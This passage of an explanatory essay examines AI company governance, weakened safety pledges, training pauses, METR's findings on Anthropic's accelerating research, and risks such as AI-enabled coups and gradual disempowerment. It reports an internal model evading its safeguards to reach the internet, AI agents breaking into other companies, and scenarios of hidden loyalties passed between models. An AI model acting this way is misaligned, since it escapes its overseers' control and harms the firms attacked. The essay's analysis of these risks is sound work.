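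Suppliers also have a claim on the company. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $81 billion at October's rate. Google and Amazon, both investors, are due about half the total. Anthropic would have to keep paying these bills during a long pause.

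Still, the share sale makes a pause more affordable if the board wants one. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised nearly $118 billion more. That would pay its cloud bills for roughly four or five years without any revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. However, Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Control over its shareholders can't protect it from that competition.

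### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought independent oversight and secured a promise of an ethics board. Google never published the board's membership, and there is little sign that the board restrained anyone.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, runs the combined group. That may give him more influence over Google's AI than he would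 have had outside the company, but his authority depends on Google.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so ordinary investors didn't force them to refuse DeepMind its independence. The founders could have accepted a less profitable arrangement, but their protection from shareholders also left them free to refuse it.

### Whose motives a structure protects

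Meta shows even more clearly that protecting managers from investors can work against safety. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15 per cent of the shares, so the investors who asked for more care couldn't outvote him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

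Anthropic's founders may deserve their power more than Zuckerberg deserves his. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a risky release, though founders who want to give billions away still have a reason to want the shares to rise. But their special share would keep a majority of the founders in charge whatever they wanted, even if they were reckless.

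| Device | What it permits | What it requires | Has anyone used it against a commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original non-profit board | Dismissing the chief executive, or closing the company | Serving the mission | Yes, in 2023, but staff and investors reversed the decision in five days |
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Replacing directors and halting releases | Ignoring investors' returns on safety matters | No publicly known veto |
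| Public benefit corporation | Giving up profit for a public purpose | Weighing that purpose, with no set weight | Directors can rely on it without saying so; shareholder suits to enforce it are very rare |
| Anthropic's Trust | Electing and removing most directors | Balancing profit with the mission | No publicly known removal of a director over safety |
| Anthropic founders' special share | Outvoting other shareholders | No particular level of safety | Too new to tell |
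| DeepMind's ethics board | Advising on the use of its technology | Unclear, because Google kept it private | No publicly known case |

A committee's power to block unsafe releases can have an effect without being used, because an executive who expects a block may never propose such a release. The empty cases in the table therefore don't prove that these structures are useless. But the cases would also be empty if executives knew that the committee would always give way, because they wouldn't think of their plans as unsafe releases for it to block. Outsiders could tell the difference if the Trust replaced a director over a safety dispute and the staff stayed, or if OpenAI's committee halted a lucrative model and the company accepted the loss.

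Even a structure that passed such a test would protect only one company. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without guardians to move quickly into any profitable business that a guarded company gives up. They also doubt that many companies will install guardians voluntarily. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another senior OpenAI researcher, adopted such a structure when they founded their own companies.

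### Why permission is still worth having

Defenders of these structures can answer that a good leader needs legal room to act well, which an ordinary company doesn't always provide. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted to limit the influence of eBay, a minority shareholder. The founders said they were protecting a site that served its community rather than maximising profit. The judge wrote that once they had chosen to run a for-profit company with outside shareholders, they couldn't openly refuse to increase its value for those shareholders.

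Anthropic's directors don't face that obstacle. They can say they are delaying a model because it might be dangerous, without inventing a claim that the delay will eventually pay for itself. This matters because safety decisions depend on honest records. If directors have to present every precaution as good business, they will struggle to defend one that is plainly bad business, and their staff may learn not to suggest it.

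Amodei argues that Anthropic has already used this freedom. Replying to a critic in October, he listed choices that he said had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Most of the choices were management's own, so they support the claim that permission helps people who already want to be careful, but they aren't evidence of what the Trust would do if those people changed their minds.

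Anthropic designed the Trust to handle rare, extreme events rather than everyday business. One such event would be a choice between being first to market and checking a model for catastrophic risks. A safeguard like this may be valuable even if it goes unused for years, but the trustees can't test it beforehand. They would have to confront the founders, thousands of employees and some of the world's largest companies for the first time during an emergency.

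## What AI companies did when safety cost them money

Anthropic's trustees have not faced such an emergency yet, but the people who run AI companies have had to choose between safety and revenue many times. Some of these choices are about whether to keep the promises in the safety policies that the leading companies have published since 2023. Such a promise is easy to make while the danger is years away, but keeping it costs the company revenue once customers are waiting and a rival has just released something better.

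### Promises that the companies weakened

In its first policy, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of danger. It promised that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", and this rule applied whatever competitors did. "Post-mitigation" means after the company has added its safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has not used the clause.

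The clause makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If one company sells a model that helps people make a pathogen, a second company's filters will stop only people who don't know about the first model. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can stop adds a new danger even if others already exist. If every company promised only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful one, every company's standard would depend on how careless that one was.

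Anthropic went further in February 2026. In 2023 it had said that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't meet the safety requirements for them. Under the new policy, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay its work until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead runs out. Without such a lead, it no longer promises to stop. Daily Sabah describes the revised policy as having two columns, one for what Anthropic will do by itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't commit to alone.

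Anthropic loosened a rule meant to restrain careful developers, arguing that if they paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is also the familiar case for having careful people build superintelligence first. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models. Anthropic also said governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

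Anthropic deserves some credit for withdrawing its promise openly instead of waiting to break it, but the new promise is much weaker. Its closest rivals are usually only a few months behind, so it would seldom have to wait longer than that, even if it still had no idea how to make its next model safe.

The new policy also relies on regular reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems that automate AI research, and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

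### Delays that the companies accepted

The companies also gave up time and sales in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. In September it again delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Lotz reports. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

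Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI the most, since it had planned to start selling the model within weeks. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another firm, so it could expect lawsuits if that happened again. Profit alone might also explain why Anthropic worked on protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft, since they are its most valuable property.

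Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos model is a clearer case of giving something up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post by a software developer, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and so probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. On 30 November, Amodei announced the 14-day wait before a new model helps to build later ones, and said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

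There is less evidence about Google and Meta. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing its model card, which describes the model's safety tests. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. In September 2026 it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but KTVU reports that the disclosure came after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about the attacks. Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

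| Date | Company | Decision | Cost the company stated | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card | None | Yes, both dates are public |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did | None | Yes, the policy is public |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause whatever rivals did | None | Yes, the policy is public |
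| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Held back Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | The wait was visible, but the lost lead is Amodei's estimate |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | No figure | No known audit |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Paused riskier training environments | No figure | No known audit |
| September 2026 | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | No figure | No known audit |
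| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | No known audit |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure | Anyone can see that it isn't on sale |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | A "very substantial" delay in a close race | Only through Anthropic's own statements |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Began a 14-day wait before new models help build others | No figure | No known audit |

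Outsiders can see what a company publishes or sells, but rarely what it trains. So they can easily confirm that a company weakened a policy, but they have to take its word for most of the sacrifices it says it made for safety. This may make the companies look worse than they are, because outsiders wouldn't know about a cautious decision that nobody announced.

### How much time six weeks bought

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project ran Anthropic's pretraining delay through their forecasting model. The delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly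 all office work by about four weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay will slow its progress by less than six weeks. According to UA.News, Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that the company's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Its researchers can also keep using the models they already have.

Lifland's estimate covers only the time gained, and Anthropic has used that time for safety work. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that some of them led capabilities work. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers. Better security could reduce the risk even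 if it caused no delay, because a thief who stole a careful company's model could use it without the company's precautions. However, Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic hasn't promised to make them permanent.

### A company that is speeding up

In the autumn when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, METR estimated that the pace of his own company, Anthropic, had roughly doubled compared with its progress on well-specified tasks between March 2024 and October 2025. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

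The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

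METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed doesn't carry over to a whole company.

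A short pause does little to slow a company moving this fast. Anthropic stopped far less than all its research for six weeks, but even if it had stopped that much and worked at double its old pace for the rest of the year, it would have made about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old pace.

METR left before Amodei announced the pretraining delay, so its findings can't show whether the delay worked. They do cover the weeks after 12 September, when he first called for a slowdown. According to The Indian Express, one unreleased model finished training in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October.

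Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Cotra of METR as saying that the company seems to have crossed it already. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who leads much of its safety work, said in November that the company would soon publish its own account of where it stood. Anthropic wrote the threshold and will judge whether it has crossed it, so an outsider's assessment is useful, though not binding.

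### What outsiders could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on any company's pace, but readers can't check much of it. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons could be true. If secrecy about what speeds up research slows down Anthropic's rivals, it protects Anthropic's profits, and it also protects the public if those rivals are careless.

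The pretraining delay is even harder to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something.

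Anthropic might have postponed pretraining that it didn't need yet. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. The dates of the unreleased models are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a large company can work on several models at once. Another reader replies that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably reveal it. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the original plan and is willing to speak.

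ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for a month, so the share price should already have reflected most of its cost. Tech Trenches reports that a major index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what the delay cost, or of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

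### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics say the companies' warnings are self-serving. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing AI hype, told reporters in June that both companies' talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a hostile public before the companies sold shares.

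The timing of the companies' warnings made people suspicious. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic announced it was on a path towards AI that could improve itself, and that the world needed a way to slow down or pause, three days after filing confidentially for its share sale. Less than a week later, OpenAI published a similar statement the day it disclosed its own filing. Tech Trenches says every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or financing event, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

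The share sales are harder to dismiss than the launches. In June, Daily Sabah reported that each company was releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks. At that rate, a warning on a random day would almost always come within three weeks of a launch.

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He first pointed out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio turned to activism without having worked for a major AI company.

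Alexander shows that some of the leaders held these views long before they could profit from them. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared companies would race and neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Alexander also thinks a corporate plot of this kind would be remarkably stupid.

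This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks Amodei made up the danger to sell shares. It is a less convincing reply to Marcus, because someone can sincerely fear extinction and still choose the timing and the remedy that suit his company. It could also make sense to reassure a public that was already frightened.

Alexander's evidence also varies by leader, and the record that supports Amodei's sincerity does not support Brockman's. Alexander cites *The New Yorker*'s account of Page Hedley, an ethics adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley presented a plan for a coalition of AI companies that would avoid an arms race. As he remembers it, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman may have changed his mind, and in November 2026 he signed the statement in which OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

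### People who left and people who stayed

Some employees have risked or given up money for their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that it and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

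Other people with similar fears have stayed. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would gladly destroy the value of his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Nobody can offer him that trade, so his statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation would be. But he may well believe that he improves the odds more by working at Anthropic than by leaving.

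The resignations show that Coxon and Kokotajlo meant what they said, but not that the companies are reckless. Hubinger and Thomas had access to much of the same information as Coxon and reached a different conclusion about what to do. But money and friendships make it easier for employees to stay, so the number who leave probably understates how many have doubts.

Former allies have also become more critical of Anthropic. Adler, once a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this without thinking Anthropic insincere, because the company nearest to superintelligence could be the most dangerous even if it were also the most careful, since it would get there first. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they didn't trust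 its leaders with such a powerful technology. Some of the people who once agreed with them now feel the same way about Anthropic.

Anthropic answers that it still wants to get companies to compete on safety. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at real cost to itself.

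### Good motives in a faster race

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, speaks of "well-meaning business leaders who are trapped in this race to the bottom". He has exchanged messages with several of them and welcomed their September calls to slow down, but wants them to make their promises legally binding. Events in 2026 support both his good opinion of the leaders and his criticism of what they are doing. Amodei feared superintelligence before he had anything to gain from saying so. By autumn 2026, his company had also made its promise to pause conditional on having a lead, doubled the speed at which it improved its models, and delayed one stage of one training run by six weeks.

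Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thinks this behaviour is rational. Suppose Amodei believes AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make matters worse, so he would ask everyone to slow down, but would keep building if they refused. This is Tan's saviour premium again, and it requires no greed, but Anthropic would still be taking a 20 per cent risk of disaster on everyone's behalf.

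Another commenter guesses that Amodei's real estimate is far lower, perhaps under 1 per cent if Anthropic gets there first with him in charge. That would make him fairly relaxed about his own project, whereas the earlier guess implies that he is making a desperate choice. In either case, he would keep building as long as he thought his rivals were more dangerous, and he might delay a training run by six weeks to fix its security.

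## What risks remain if the system obeys good people

Suppose a developer who thinks this way builds the first superintelligence and is right to be confident. The system does what its operators tell it to do, and they want what is good for everyone. But these people won't be in charge forever, and they may be wrong about what is good.

### When someone else takes control

In AD 180 the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom historians have mostly admired, left the empire to his son Commodus, who became a tyrant. Twelve years later the head of Commodus's guard joined the plot that killed him. Even a tyrant needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse.

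Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove soldiers' power to stop a coup by refusing orders. The paper was published by Forethought, a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could change the world. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots that always obeyed orders would have attacked. A plotter wouldn't need a whole army of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

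A leader could demand this obedience openly. For example, a president might insist that military robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and the rushed designers might never decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could do it secretly, by replacing the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and telling them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually the army would buy one that had it. A small group could also keep for itself the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

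A good person who controls the system could lose it to an ambitious colleague, a thief or a bad successor. The new ruler could then replace even the allies who helped him, and might stay in power indefinitely. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, calls this danger comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself but much more neglected.

The philosopher Simon Friederich goes further, arguing that aligning AI with its operators is itself a danger to liberal democracy. The risk from misaligned AI might be very high at first but would fall almost to zero once people had learned to align it, while the risk from aligned AI would last as long as the AI did, because its operators could change their minds or hand it to someone worse. Suppose a country changes leader every eight years, and there is a 5 per cent chance that each new leader would use the system to stay in power permanently.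 Over 12 changes, or about a century, the chance of at least one such leader is 46 per cent.

Friederich doubts that a democracy could solve this by letting only elected leaders use the system, under strict rules. He compares such a system to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules. If the leader broke the rules, other people would have to stop him without help from the system, the most powerful thing in the country.

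He would prefer AI that isn't aligned with any particular operator. Many generations would develop it as a shared project, and it would be independent enough to respect people's rights and resist anyone who tried to take it over. He suggests academia and constitutional courts as rough models.

Forethought proposes a smaller change: keep AI systems generally obedient, but train them to refuse certain orders. The systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces would use AI from several developers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar believe that such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now. A determined leader might remove some of the measures, but the three think many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. They also hope that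 leaders will support the measures while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power.

Rules for what the system should refuse to do would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting legally, and the system would have to choose between them. A would-be dictator can also do a lot legally, by lobbying or by prosecuting opponents for offences that the authorities usually ignore. Friederich's more independent system could resist him more broadly, but it might also resist a decent government that was trying to correct it. Adding more refusals leaves a tyrant less room but makes the builders' own mistakes harder to fix.

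### Good people with mistaken values

Even if nobody ever took power from the builders, their mistakes could last. Suppose the British government of 1850 had used an obedient superintelligence to make its values permanent. Lord John Russell's ministers were reformers by the standards of their time. Parliament had abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and in 1850 it limited the hours that women and young people could work in textile mills.

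If a superintelligence had faithfully enforced the idea of a good society held by British ministers during the Irish famine, the ban on slavery would have lasted for ever, which would have been a great good. But it would also have kept women from voting in parliamentary elections, given wives' earnings to their husbands, punished sex between men with death, and kept India under British rule without the consent of Indians. It would have enforced the ministers' restrictions on relief during the famine, which killed about a million people. The ministers had restricted relief partly because they sincerely believed that it would make the poor dependent.

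An obedient superintelligence could have helped correct factual mistakes. It could have told ministers that burning coal would warm the climate, years before experiments showed that carbon dioxide traps heat. It could also have predicted how many deaths closing the soup kitchens would cause.

Mistakes about values are harder to correct in this way. In 1867 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed giving women the vote on the same terms as men. Parliament heard his arguments and rejected the proposal by 196 votes to 73. Some women got the vote in 1918, after decades of campaigning and after most of the men who had voted against Mill were dead. A government with permanent power could have ignored the campaigners and outlasted them.

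Ministers who felt sure about the place of women might never have asked an AI adviser for its opinion, even if it were more persuasive than Mill. If it could change their minds whether or not they wanted to listen, they would hardly control it.

A modest government could make permanent only the rules that let later generations change their minds, such as free speech and regular elections. This would be much safer than making a whole moral code permanent. Even so, a government doing this in 1850 would have had to decide who could vote, and it would have left out most of the population.

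People today may be making equally serious mistakes, perhaps in how they treat animals, without being able to tell which of their convictions are wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that humanity could lose its influence even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its operator asked. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because none of the three could function without people. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

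Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour. Shops sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they do useful work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, they would lose much of their income. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Fewer people would train for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines even more necessary.

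Workers' loss of economic influence might look like prosperity at first. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while the share paid to workers fell from 60 per cent to 6. Workers would earn as much in total as before, but they would have only a tenth of their former influence over what the economy produced. If AI-run businesses later outbid people for land and energy, some people might be unable to afford necessities.

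Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Many harmful ideas have survived, but those that ruined the communities that believed them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things with one another could keep such ideas circulating without human believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would end once AI made human labour obsolete.

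Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, and their writing became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. This has given even some autocracies a reason to educate their citizens and extend their rights. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration could also become less accountable. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law was.

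People could try to use one of these systems to protect the others, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this outcome.

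Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. He notes that the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe always makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, organise and fight back. He cites a historian's comparison of technology to an open door that people still have to decide to go through.

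He is surely right that people won't all accept this quietly, and American voters have already passed dozens of local restrictions on data centres. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed while the economy still runs on human work. At that stage, rising incomes may make the loss of influence hard to notice.

A good government that controlled every superintelligence could prevent much of this. It could reserve some jobs and all important decisions for people, and no rival would gain an advantage by giving them to AI. But everyone would then depend on that government staying good, which is the danger Friederich worries about.

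### Several obedient systems

Good people who control a superintelligence could avoid this by giving away some of their power before anyone could steal or inherit it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely shared power would be safer. But if sharing power means giving many people their own superintelligence, they may use those systems against one another.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because that seems easier than giving them good values and because the people in charge like power. Unless someone stops further development, more and more people will have AGIs that can improve themselves. Any of these people could tell a system to hide, build up its intelligence and weapons, and strike. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win.

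He also thinks good motives are a disadvantage in this contest, because a decent person would hesitate to order a secret robot army or risk a nuclear war, while a ruthless one might not. The worst of the holders would then tend to control the future, even if most of them were good.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of holders. If each has a one in a thousand chance of ordering an attack in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack within 50 years is 22 per cent with five holders and 92 per cent with 50. Herd sees some reason for hope in the fact that the world has so far avoided nuclear war with nine nuclear-armed states. Friederich is less reassured, because a nuclear strike crosses an obvious line, while an AI attack could be gradual, secret and easy to deny, which would make it harder to deter.

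One commenter argued that if the first attacker can win, as Herd claims, then good people who get such a system first should be able to stop everyone else from building one. Herd replied that this might be possible but would be bloody, so good people would put it off. He later decided that the first groups with AGI would probably see the danger and try anyway. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use as little force as possible. They would then build a system with good values of its own before someone ruthless took over. This plan requires a few people to take power over the whole world and then give it up.

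If rivals all wanted peace, their aligned AI advisers might help by designing an agreement that each side could check. Herd is open to this but hasn't seen a convincing proposal, and he doubts that even a handful of holders of superintelligence could keep the peace indefinitely without such an agreement.

Holders could also share control of a few systems instead of giving everyone a separate one. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. Suppose each official has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a coup. If an order needs approval from three of five officials and they decide independently, the chance that at least three support the coup is under 1 per cent. The benefit shrinks if one president appoints all five, because he can choose people loyal to him.

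### Commanding what nobody can follow

Officials can judge when to withhold approval only if they understand what they are approving. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. A committee that met each morning to review the previous day's work might face a year's reasoning from a single copy of the system, and there could be millions of copies.

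Suppose the system's operators asked it for cheap, clean energy. It would make thousands of decisions about land, materials and risk that they had never thought about, and they might have objected to some of them. It could summarize these decisions honestly, but it would have to choose what to leave out. The operators wouldn't know when to tell it to stop, even though it would obey if they did.

Altman and Brockman make a similar point in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They propose rising limits on AI's intelligence, partly because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This is a notable admission from a company trying to build superintelligence, because it means that solving alignment would not be enough.

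People's growing abilities and better safety methods could justify raising the limits. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

In a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman wrote that monitoring and alignment would hold back progress in the short term, but that society would soon have to answer "a very deep question" about how much smarter than people AI should become.

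Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, criticized the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a short commentary with the same title as the essay. He called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair if each company decides for itself when a limit may rise, since a company that wants to continue will usually find some reason for confidence. But if someone independent decides, a developer that couldn't show it was able to monitor its models would have to stop, so the criticism is too harsh.

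A limit on how intelligent each model can be wouldn't restrict how many models run. A million copies of a system only slightly more intelligent than a person could do far more than any committee could follow. To keep people in control, the limit would also have to cover how much work and how many decisions they hand over to AI.

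## What level of risk would be acceptable

Anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence needs to know roughly how much risk would remain after every precaution, and how much risk is acceptable. Experts can only guess how much would remain, and even people who care equally about humanity disagree greatly about how much to accept.

### What the estimates are worth

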